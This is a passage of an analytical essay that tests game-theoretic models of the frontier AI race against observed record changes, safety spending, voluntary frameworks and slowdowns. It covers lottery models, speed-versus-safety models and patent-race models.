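(14 − 7)²/7 + (5 − 7)²/7 + (2 − 7)²/7 = 11.1

An equal lottery would produce a result at least this large only about 0.4% of the time, so it fits poorly with how the records are divided.

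We can repair the lottery by giving OpenAI a 14 in 21 chance of each record, Anthropic 5 in 21 and Google 2 in 21. We chose these chances to match the division of records, so that fact no longer tests the model, but the number of changes still does. Shuffling the 21 records at random gives an average of 10.3 changes with a standard deviation of 1.7. The observed 12 is about one standard deviation above that average, so the unequal lottery passes.

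None of these toy models includes investment, strategy or danger, so they make no predictions about safety spending, frameworks or slowdowns. The lotteries also don't predict how long a record lasts. A serious race model that reproduces only the number of changes does no better than a lottery.

### Does the counting rule change the verdict?

Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra shared the top score in October 2026, and that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November. The table below shows the results of repeating both tests of the equal lottery on these newer data and under other counting rules.

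| Counting rule | Records: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Changes of firm | Changes the lottery predicts | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 records to Astra | 14, 5, 2 | 12 of 20 | 13.3 ± 2.1 | 0.4% |
| Table of leaders, to Astra | 14, 3, 2 | 10 of 18 | 12.0 ± 2.0 | 0.1% |
| The same, with Fable 5 ranked below GPT-5.5 Pro | 14, 2, 2 | 8 of 17 | 11.3 ± 1.9 | 0.03% |
| Clear differences only, to 1 September 2026 | 6, 0, 1 | 2 of 6 | 4.0 ± 1.2 | 2% |
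| 21 records plus Fable 5.2 | 14, 6, 2 | 13 of 21 | 14.0 ± 2.2 | 0.6% |
| The same, counting Opus 5.5's tie as a record | 14, 7, 2 | 13 of 22 | 14.7 ± 2.2 | 0.9% |

In every row, the lottery passes on the number of changes and fails on the division of records. The test based on clear differences has little power, though, because it uses only seven records.

The permanent-leader model is more sensitive to the rule. Under the clear-differences rule, the lead changes firms twice only if GPT-5's score is treated as exact. In July, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 an interval of 147.3 to 156.3, while Gemini 3 Pro's interval started at 150.9. With those figures, Google would never have taken a clear lead, and OpenAI would have led throughout. A determined defender of the permanent-leader model could therefore attribute every change to noise.

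That defence is weak because a firm that is always ahead shouldn't trail on so many measures. Other firms also lead on other measures, such as the Intelligence Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall ECI but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

Even the order of events can be ambiguous. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. But TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog post that took its dates from the developers, lists Fable 5.2's release as 9 November and Carbon's as a day later. Google therefore had no time in the lead here if we count by release date, though it may have led briefly if we count by when the scores appeared.

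A better test would use many plausible rankings instead of one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the ECI with better-justified error estimates and direct comparisons between AI models. A tester could draw thousands of plausible sets of scores from such a Bayesian model, count how often the leading firm changes in each set, and compare the full range of counts with the race model's prediction.

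Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points to a problem with how the new version handles perfect scores. On the logistic curve behind the original ECI, expected scores never reach 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability unless someone replaces it with a slightly lower number. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, replacing it with 99% implies a capability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% implies 33 points. Other benchmarks reduce the effect on the overall score, but it matters most for the strongest models, which set the records.

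### Why three firms?

The lottery has three firms because we already know that three firms set all the records. Choosing this number after seeing the results helps the lottery pass.

With N equal firms, each new record goes to a different firm from the last with probability (N − 1)/N. Over 20 steps, the lottery predicts 10 changes of record holder for two firms, 15 for four, 16 for five and 16.7 for six. The observed count of 12 is within two standard deviations of the prediction for two, three or four firms, but not for five or more. Adding a fourth firm with no records also worsens the lottery's already poor fit to the firms' shares of records, raising the chi-square value from 11.1 to 21.9.

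Someone choosing the firms in advance could have included every firm within six months of the record. At the end of 2024, that rule would have selected six firms, and the six-firm lottery would have failed on the number of changes too. At the end of 2023, it would have selected only OpenAI, and a lottery with one firm is the permanent-leader model. So the apparent success of the three-firm lottery depends on information that nobody had when the race began.

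### Which facts tell models apart?

A fact helps choose between two models only if its probability differs between them. The probability of exactly 12 lead changes in 20 steps is 15% in a lottery among three equal firms and 12% in a lottery between two. Observing 12 changes therefore barely favours three firms over two, though it rules out a permanent leader if the changes are real.

The division of records is much more informative. The observed split is about 250 times as likely under the unequal lottery as under the equal one. This ratio overstates the case for the unequal lottery, since we chose its probabilities to fit the split, but the chi-square test still shows that the equal lottery fits poorly.

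Short leads and fast catch-up mainly count against models in which an early leader pulls away. They do little to distinguish models in which followers copy the leader from models in which luck decides each round. That requires evidence about mechanisms, such as whether followers fall further behind when leaders withhold their AI systems from release, or whether a firm that falls behind keeps investing. Meta's continued spending after Llama 4 is useful evidence on the second question, but Meta is only one firm, and its large advertising business may make it atypical.

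A modest safety share is also easy to match. Any model in which safety is costly and its benefits are shared can produce a low share, and the modeller can usually adjust the cost until the share falls between 2% and 6%. Testing whether the share falls when rivals get closer would be more demanding, but no firm has published a data series that could show this. Slowdowns are harder to match. If a model implies that no firm ever slows down unless its rivals do, a single unilateral pause contradicts it, so it matters whether firms paused in 2026 out of caution or to make repairs.

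### The risk of fitting six facts too well

Goettler and Gordon used 15 statistics to estimate seven parameters. A race model with parameters for copying, costs, prizes, danger, patience and the number of firms could easily have as many parameters as there are facts about AI competition, in which case it could match all the facts and still be wrong.

Extra parameters can also make a model fit facts it would otherwise fail to explain. When AMD had the faster processor, its market share never rose above 22%. The model of Intel and AMD fits this fact with an estimate that customers would pay $194 more for Intel's brand. That estimate may well be right, but a large enough brand effect could have fit almost any low market share. A modeller could likewise explain OpenAI's many ECI records by assuming that OpenAI is better at research.

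Trying many models creates a similar problem. Suppose a model with no merit has a 50% chance of matching each fact, and the six facts amount to five independent tests because short leads and fast catch-up overlap. The model has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five. If a theorist tries 20 unrelated models like this, there is a 47% chance that at least one passes them all.

The same applies to searching for new statistics. In the series of 21 records, OpenAI took the record all six times that Anthropic or Google lost it. An equal lottery would produce this only 1 time in 64. This is weaker evidence against the lottery than it seems, because we noticed the pattern by looking through the series, and a short series usually contains something unusual.

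The best protection against overfitting is to fit the model to older data and test it on newer data. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had set 10 of 14 records, and Anthropic and Google had set 2 each. In an unequal lottery with those chances, Anthropic would win about one of the next eight records on average. It won four of the eight up to Fable 5.2, counting Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1. The chance of at least four wins was only about 2%, so a model that fitted the past perfectly did badly on the following year.

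This time the result depends heavily on the counting rule. Without Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic won two of six, and the chance of winning at least two was 21%. Eight records are too few to establish that Anthropic has become stronger relative to OpenAI, but enough to cast doubt on the old shares.

### Would a good fit survive automated research?

The most serious objection to these tests is that AI may soon do most AI research, and the race could then look nothing like it has since 2022. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. That is a judgement about the model's abilities, not a measurement of faster progress, but it suggests that the change may come soon.

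Present data can't settle the matter. Suppose two models both match a 28-point rise in the top score over two years. In the first, progress is a steady 14 points a year. In the second, AI increasingly speeds up research, so the pace starts at 11.6 points a year and grows by 20% annually. Halfway through, their predicted scores differ by 1.3 points, less than the typical error in one ECI score. Three years after the data end, however, the pace in the second model is 29 points a year. A follower six months behind would then trail by 14 points, compared with 7 in the first model.

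In the second model, the lead in months has not changed. Short leads are therefore compatible with a growing gap in capability. A race model in which a large enough gap decides the outcome could fit today's facts and still end very differently.

Economic forecasters have had a similar problem. Ciccarelli and Kornprobst (2026), in *Still fit for purpose?*, write that no model can be expected to forecast accurately after an unforeseen structural break, a fundamental change in how the economy works. When the European Central Bank reran its old projections with the actual energy prices and interest rates, its models still underestimated the surge in inflation, partly because large price shocks have proportionally bigger effects than small ones. Similarly, a race model fitted while AI gives researchers modest help could underestimate what happens when it gives them a great deal, even if the modeller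 correctly predicts how capable AI becomes.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, and no firm pulled away afterwards, so the facts have already held through one large acceleration. But that acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models, which rivals learned to build within months. An automated research system that a firm keeps to itself might be much harder to copy.

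The objection also helps some models that fail today. A model of the last few months before a decisive breakthrough could be right about those months even if it contradicts how firms behave now, when they earn large revenues and expect the race to continue. Anyone defending a model this way should say in advance what would show that this stage has begun, because otherwise no evidence could count against the model. One reasonable sign would be followers' lags growing steadily as leaders use AI more in research.

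## Do models of a choice between speed and safety fit the facts?

These models can explain why firms spend little on safety, but they do not address most of the other facts, and some of the models conflict with evidence that firms have slowed down when their rivals did not. In all of them, a firm gives up safety to gain speed. They leave out how the technology gap between firms changes over time, so a firm's past progress never affects how fast it or its rivals can move next.

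### Why a small lead leaves little room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

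When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on e and on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team. To see why, consider when the second team would try to overtake:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ.
2. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, because that is the chance that its AI succeeds.
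3. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking therefore pays if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't provoke the second team into overtaking. This level is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, where Δ is the lead and e is the enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. At that level, overtaking and conceding are each worth 0.1 to the second team. If the leader raised its safety to 0.3, overtaking would be worth 0.2 and conceding only 0.15.

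Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the average gap between the top two. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, so with n teams the average gap is μ/(n + 1). With μ = 0.4 and e = 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 73% for two teams, 80% for three and 89% for six.

The chance of disaster also depends on what teams know about each other's capability. With three teams and the same values, it is 73% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, 85% if each knows only its own, and 80% if each knows every team's. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the real world was close to the first case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier firms now know a lot about their rivals' released models and much less about unreleased ones, which puts them somewhere between the second and third cases.

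### Did safety fall when GPT-4's lead ended?

To apply the formula to frontier firms, we need to express Δ in real units. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, defines capability as how quickly a firm could develop transformative AI if it took no precautions. On that reading, a lead is best measured in months. If full safety would delay a project by M months, a leader that is L months ahead chooses

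s = min(1, L / (e·M))

Suppose that full safety takes two years and enmity is 0.5. GPT-4's lead lasted 11.6 months, which would allow a safety level of 0.97. Since then, the closest rivals have usually matched a leader within 1.5 to 4 months, which would allow only 0.13 to 0.33. The two-year figure is invented, but as long as full safety is out of reach in both periods, the leader's safety should have fallen by a factor of three to eight.

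The evidence on whether firms put less into safety as leads shortened is mixed. OpenAI spent seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 when no rival had an equally good model, then disbanded its Superalignment team less than three months after Claude 3 Opus took the lead. Firms also weakened their safety frameworks in 2025 and 2026. But OpenAI had reportedly been refusing the Superalignment team's requests for compute while it still had a long lead, and most of the known slowdowns came in 2026, when leads were short. The obvious test would be to compare the share of resources a firm devoted to safety before and after February 2024, but no firm has published those figures.

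The model's prediction about changes of lead depends on how we match it to history. If we treat everything since 2022 as one race with fixed capabilities, the team that starts ahead wins, so the model wrongly predicts that the lead never changes hands. If we treat each release as a separate race with newly drawn capabilities, the model becomes the equal lottery, which matches the number of changes but not OpenAI's large share of the records.

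The second reading also implies an absurdly high risk. Eighteen models took the lead between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. If each had a safety level of 0.2, the chance that none of them caused a disaster would be less than one in a trillion. The race model therefore makes sense only for a final race to a transformative system, and it does not predict who leads before that.

### Does adding firms make a race more dangerous?

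*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the abstract safety level with a budget. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. Splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

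When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a firm, that doom means a loss of 300 for every firm, and that AGI brings doom 30% of the time. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20 to the winner. But if a firm quits and the others continue, it still faces the expected loss of 90 from doom. If it stays as one of three equal rivals, it also has a one-in-three chance of winning, which improves its expected payoff from −90 to about −67.

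According to an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, this helps explain why some AI leaders warn about catastrophe while spending billions on AI. It also gives firms a selfish reason to support rules that bind everyone, which fits the offers by Amodei and Hassabis to slow down if all their competitors do.

The model can be tested against the safety share because it defines a firm's safety effort as a fraction of its resources. It can produce a low share if there are enough firms, but its more interesting prediction is that the share changes with the number of firms. The number of firms within six months of the ECI record was one at the end of 2023, six at the end of 2024 and three at the end of 2025. If the pool had been fixed, the model predicts that the safety share would have dropped in 2024 and partly recovered in 2025.

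Nobody can check this without data on the share of resources spent on safety over time, and the pool of resources wasn't fixed, because spending on compute grew enormously. In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it lowers the risk when there are fewer firms than a critical number and raises it when there are more. We don't know that number, so the model is consistent with safety having either improved or worsened.

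The model's prediction that rivals will slow down if one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously fits the facts less well. Rivals published frameworks soon after Anthropic did, but none is known to have slowed down in response to another firm. The best defence of the model is that a framework is not a convincing commitment if its owner can rewrite it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds, in a related model, that rivals slow only part of the way when one lab restrains itself.

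An earlier model by one of the same economists gives the opposite answer about numbers. In Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each firm chooses how few restrictions to put on its AI, x, and a catastrophe happens if the highest x exceeds an unknown threshold. If there is no catastrophe, firm i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / Σ xⱼ^α

where α measures how decisive an advantage is. The gain from loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two firms, 0.22 for three and 0.14 for six. With more rivals, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. The cost of a catastrophe falls much less as firms are added, provided they value the prize much less than survival, so two firms are the most reckless number and extra firms make the race safer.

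Polborn's model assumes that the only drawback of restrictions is lost strength, and that every surviving firm has a product to compete with. The 2026 model assumes that safety uses up scarce resources and that firms race to arrive first. Gan agrees with the later result, finding that each lab races harder as labs are added, but this assumes that the number of labs doesn't affect the industry's total hazard at a given level of research.

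The known unilateral slowdowns conflict with the 2025 model if even one of them was a cautious choice rather than a repair. In the model, the most reckless firm alone determines the risk, so a firm that is stricter than that rival reduces its own chance of winning without lowering the risk. It should therefore loosen its restrictions until it matches that rival. Firms also differ in how careful they appear to be, whereas every firm in the model ends up equally reckless.

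### How the length of the race changes the result

The models so far have a single decision. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses an idealised race of many rounds, in which teams develop AI safely or unsafely. Safe development costs more and is slower. Unsafe development is s times as fast, but with probability p an unsafe winner suffers a disaster and loses what it gained. The model is evolutionary, meaning that teams tend to copy strategies that earn more, and it predicts which strategy spreads.

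In a short race, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. An unsafe team finishes s times sooner, so the prize is worth s times as much per round. If we measure payoffs in units of the prize a lone safe team would earn per round, two rivals get:

| Own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/s. But safety spreads only if it earns more than unsafe development against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That requires 1/2 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s). Between these two levels of risk, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off if all teams were safe. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives the same range. If unsafe teams are 1.5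 times as fast (s = 1.5), the range runs from a 33% risk to a 78% risk.

That follow-up set the prize at 10,000 and the income shared each round at 4, and compared races of 100 and 1,000,000 rounds. Averaged over all rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round in the short race and 0.01 in the long one. The threat of exposure is therefore a stronger deterrent in the long race. A team found cutting corners loses that round's income but keeps its progress. For an unsafe team that moves 1.5 times as fast as its safe rival, the lost income is less than 2% of its average earnings per round in the short race and over 99% in the long one.

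Frontier firms resemble teams in a long race in one respect, because they already earn tens of billions of dollars a year and could lose customers if they seem careless. But their leaders often talk as if the race will end in a few years, in which case the prize would outweigh this revenue. The model can therefore predict either careful or careless firms, depending on how long the race lasts, which nobody knows.

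The model does worse at explaining leads. If one team is always unsafe and its rival is always safe, the gap grows by half a step every round. If both choose the same strategy, they stay level. Neither pattern matches the frontier, where followers catch up and then overtake. The fit improves a little if each team copies its rival's last move. If one team opens with an unsafe move and its rival with a safe one, the first is half a step ahead after every odd round and level after every even one. Leads are then short and catch-up is fast, but the same team leads every time.

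### What people did in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game online. The data cover 338 participants in 172 pairs, with only one player's data for six of the pairs. Each participant ran a company that moved 1 step in a round if it chose Safe and 1.5 steps if it chose Unsafe. Each player earned 1 unit per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

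The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The researchers later added the 10% condition to test a prediction that differences would be larger at lower risk.

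The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The clearest pattern was imitation. Among tied players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of position was weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). Leaving out players' first choices made this effect slightly smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

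The effect of position also depended on what the player had just done. After a player chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply that being further ahead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again. It is therefore too strong to say that falling behind drives unsafe development. The researchers also warn that the associations may not be causal.

The behaviour of real firms gives the pattern some support. All nine known slowdowns came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two firms most often in front, though they may simply publicise theirs more. The experiment is a poor guide to catastrophe in any case, because a trailing player could choose Unsafe knowing that it carried a risk only if they won the race. When the hazard is shared, a trailing firm suffers even if its rival causes the disaster.

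To explain the choices, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies, two of which copy the opponent's last move. The model reproduced the broad pattern across risk levels, but it fit best with a lot of randomness. At the best-fitting setting, when a player compares two strategies, one that earns 20 units more has only a 55% chance of replacing the other. The fit is therefore weak evidence that the incentives in the model caused the behaviour.

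AI systems have played the same game, with even less consistent results. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in races of two to five players. Adding players had no uniform effect, so the results don't settle the disagreement over how the number of players matters. Some models could recall the rules but had trouble keeping track of the race or calculating payoffs, so their choices may be weak evidence about the incentives.

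### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. People who think a country or firm must race often describe AI competition this way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) puts their reasoning in a payoff table where racing is each side's best choice, then rejects that reasoning. It argues that racing raises several risks, may bring smaller benefits than it seems to, and makes opponents more likely to race.

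In the short race above, whether the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma depends on the level of risk. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, they do so only when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 67%. Below 33%, both teams are better off being unsafe, so there is no dilemma. Above 67%, a team prefers to be safe if its rival is safe, so it needs only to be confident that its rival will be. Between 67% and 78%, unsafe development still spreads because a safe team that misjudges its rival gets nothing.

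Work on rivalry between countries has moved in a similar direction. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding the risk of existential catastrophe to the game could create conditions for cooperation. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to stop developing superintelligence.

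*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt every player no matter who caused it, so its size cancels out of the decision about when to deploy and doesn't deter anyone. If so, no firm would delay a system out of fear of a shared catastrophe. OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays are evidence against the model only to the extent that this fear explains them, and repairs or fear of losing customers can explain several.

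Competition can also directly delay a release. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci showed that firms may deploy too early to be first, or hold back to learn from rivals' experience. Anthropic released the first Claude only after public models had nearly caught up with it, which looks a little like holding back to learn from rivals. But Anthropic's stated reason was safety research, and it could have had both motives.

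A pause that a firm announced in advance and let others verify would help distinguish the two readings. Rivals would carry on if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, but might match the pause if they were in a game where each firm's choice depends on its confidence that others will pause too. Anthropic disclosed its delay to pretraining before it began, and no rival is known to have matched it. That slightly favours the prisoner's dilemma, though outsiders couldn't verify the delay. The offers to pause together are equally slight evidence for the other reading.

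### Promises without penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) added pledges to the idealised race. Teams can act alone or enter a binding agreement to develop safely, and either their peers or an institution punishes those who break it. With these sanctions, voluntary commitments led to good outcomes for society in every short-race scenario the researchers considered.

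With the payoffs above, if the risk of disaster is 50% and unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, a team that keeps its promise alongside a safe rival earns 0.5 per round, and one that breaks it earns 0.75. The penalty therefore has to exceed 0.25, half of what a team earns by keeping its promise. California's fines for breaking a framework are far below that level for a firm of Anthropic's size.

Before 2026, even those fines didn't exist, so frameworks were promises without a formal penalty. The model explains well why such promises would not hold, and several firms did loosen theirs. However, it doesn't explain why most frontier firms made them. If breaking a promise carries no penalty, signing it neither helps nor hurts a firm, so the model is compatible with all of them signing or none. The model also only allows a team to keep or break its promise, whereas firms rewrote theirs.

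Defenders of the model could count bad publicity and angry employees as sanctions, but these seem to have done little to the companies that broke their Seoul promise to publish a framework. The White House Accord has the same gap. In Gan's model, the accord wouldn't slow the race because it neither limits speed nor reduces what each lab gains from going faster.

### Verdicts on the six facts

| Fact | Armstrong and colleagues | Polborn | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Han and colleagues' race | Han and colleagues' pledges |
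|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short leads | Silent: chance sets the lead | Reproduces, but only because all firms tie | Silent | Reproduces if players copy each other, but the leader never changes | Silent |
| Fast catch-up | Silent | Silent | Silent | Reproduces if players copy each other, but nobody overtakes | Silent |
| Few frontier firms | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Modest safety spending | Reproduces a low level if leads are short, but measures safety as a chance of success | Silent: restraint costs no money | Reproduces if there are enough firms | Silent: the modeller sets the cost of safety | Silent |
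| Voluntary frameworks | Silent | Silent | Silent: covers only convincing commitments | Silent | Silent on adoption, reproduces weak promises |
| Occasional slowdowns | Silent | Contradicts | Silent | Contradicts if players only copy each other | Silent |

Most entries in the table are "silent" because these models take the number of firms as given and, apart from the idealised race, have no sequence of moves. The two verdicts on slowdowns are based on the assumption that at least one slowdown was voluntary.

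### Is it enough to isolate one mechanism?

The modellers would say that they never aimed to match six facts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that they could have added uncertainty, unequal enmities or a process that unfolds over time, but thought the simple version was enough to be useful. Pham and colleagues likewise defend the idealised race as useful because it lets a researcher change one condition while holding everything else fixed.

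This is a good defence of leaving some facts out of a model. A model of how a lead affects safety doesn't need to explain why there are three frontier firms. The same defence implies that the 80% chance of disaster in the example is not a forecast, and that anyone who quotes such a figure as one is misusing the model.

The defence is weaker when people use these models to recommend policy, because the models must then get at least the direction of an effect right. Polborn's two models both isolate competition under a shared risk of catastrophe, but they lead to different conclusions about whether merging frontier firms would make the race safer. The direction evidently depends on the assumptions that each model holds fixed. Such a result is much more trustworthy if models with different assumptions also produce it.

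Many of these models assume that the winner takes all, which is already doubtful. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models mostly describe winner-takes-all races and arms races, and that AI development need not work that way. Frontier firms already split large revenues, and some own stakes in their rivals. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, both facts would lower enmity (e) and so allow more safety for the same lead. In the example, halving e from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4.

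The models' central claim, that a lead lets a developer take more care over safety, can also be tested before the race ends. Anthropic's 6% figure comes from a week when it led the ECI by less than a point, so a comparable figure from a period with a much larger lead would begin to test the claim.

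## Do models of a race that unfolds over time fit the facts?

Some of these models reproduce short leads and fast catch-up, but only if followers can copy the leader, get lucky or make progress unseen. Otherwise the leader stays ahead, which has not happened since 2023. One 2026 model also explains why a leader might slow down on its own. None predicts how much firms spend on safety.

### Why a laggard gives up

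In a patent race, the first firm to make an invention gets the whole reward. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), asked when such a race stays competitive and when it leaves one firm alone. In their first example, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. One firm could profit from the research, but both would lose money if neither ever quit. Even a tiny head start then decides the race:

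1. Both firms gain experience at the same rate, so the firm that started first always has more.
2. It is therefore the first to reach the point where staying in pays even if its rival never quits.
3. From then on the rival can't drive it out, and would lose money by staying.
4. The rival can foresee all this, so it quits at the start.

The follower quits even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, because it has no prospect of becoming the favourite. Leapfrogging here means overtaking the leader in accumulated progress, and Fudenberg and colleagues give two ways to make it possible.

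The first is luck at an intermediate stage. Suppose that a patent is worth 100 and firms discount the future at 10% a year. The first stage of research costs 16 a year and succeeds at a rate of 0.3 a year, and the second costs 10 a year and succeeds at a rate of 0.5. A firm alone in the second stage expects to earn (0.5 × 100 − 10)/(0.1 + 0.5) = 66.7. If both firms get there, each expects 40/(0.1 + 1) = 36.4. While both are in the first stage, research brings each an expected 0.3 × 66.7 = 20 a year, which is more than the 16 it costs, so both compete. Luck decides which firm reaches the second stage first. The other can then expect only 0.3 × 36.4 = 10.9 a year from research that costs 16, so it quits.

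The second way is hidden progress. In each period, a firm takes zero, one or two steps and sees its rival's choice only afterwards. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A follower one step behind can therefore catch up by taking two steps when the leader takes only one to save money.

The follower rarely catches up. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 12, and the leader is three steps from the finish while the follower is four away. In equilibrium the follower quits 96% of the time and the leader moves slowly 32% of the time, so the follower has only about a 1.4% chance of drawing level in that round. A follower two or more steps behind always quits. A larger prize makes a follower one step behind try harder but doesn't help one that is two steps behind.

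### Do real laggards behave this way?

The information lag gives a rough guide to how many months a step represents, although a step has no natural length in months. One step is the progress a firm makes at the slower speed in the time it takes to see what its rival has done. If frontier firms learn of each other's progress about three months late, two steps equal around six months of progress at the slower speed.

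By that measure, Google, Anthropic and Meta should all have quit at some point, but none did. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI did leave the race, as the theory predicts.

The theory has a good explanation for why some laggards stayed in the race. A laggard quits only if it would lose money on research while its rival continues. Fudenberg and colleagues note that if both firms could profit while competing, each would do best to stay whatever the other did, and no lead could drive a rival out. Frontier firms may be in this position because they earn revenue during the race, although Anthropic still made an operating loss in the first half of 2026.

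The exits are also weaker support than they look. Adept blamed the effort of raising money, and the model has no investors to persuade.

A later model, from Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), concerns effort rather than exit. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. This fits poorly with frontier AI, where people at the leading firms evidently still think about their rivals long after the start. OpenAI wrote a clause about rivals' releases into its safety framework, and Amodei and Hassabis both said they would prefer a slower pace if their competitors slowed too.

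Harris and Vickers's second model, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), adds uncertainty about how quickly research succeeds. In it, the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. As the model predicts, Chinese followers spend far less on compute than American leaders. But they also have less money and face export controls, so their lower spending may have little to do with their position in the race. Meta's spending rose as it fell behind, which is weak evidence against the model.

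If leaders try harder than followers and nothing else helps followers, gaps should also tend to widen. But no firm has led its nearest rival by more than about 8 ECI points, so either followers have been unusually lucky or something else helps them.

### Races without a finish line

In 2001, Aghion and colleagues built a different kind of competition, step-by-step innovation, into a model of economic growth. Two firms compete in the same market indefinitely, and their profits depend on who is ahead and by how much. A firm that is behind must catch up before it can take the lead. It keeps trying because there is always another round, and it may also imitate the leader. Firms that are level have a strong reason to innovate because a small lead lets one of them escape intense price competition.

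In the simplest version, firms are either level or one step apart. Let a be the rate at which each level firm pulls ahead and b the rate at which a follower catches up. Over a long period, firms must move apart as often as they draw level:

2a × (share of time level) = b × (share of time apart)

If each firm pulls ahead at a rate of two times a year when the firms are level, and a follower catches up at a rate of four times a year, the firms are level half the time and a lead lasts three months on average. That agrees with the lags of the closest rivals, but we chose the catch-up rate, b, to be consistent with those lags, so the agreement doesn't test the model.

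Which firm leads next is a better test. If the two firms are equally good, each new lead is equally likely to go to either. With OpenAI as one firm and all its rivals as the other, the record should change sides 10 times, give or take 2.2, in the 20 steps up to GPT-6 Astra. It changed sides 12 times. OpenAI set 14 of the 21 records, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 19% of the time. Step-by-step innovation therefore passes both tests, but combining all the rivals makes the test on the division of records much easier to pass. If Anthropic and Google each count as a separate firm equal to OpenAI, the model becomes the three-firm lottery, which fails that test.

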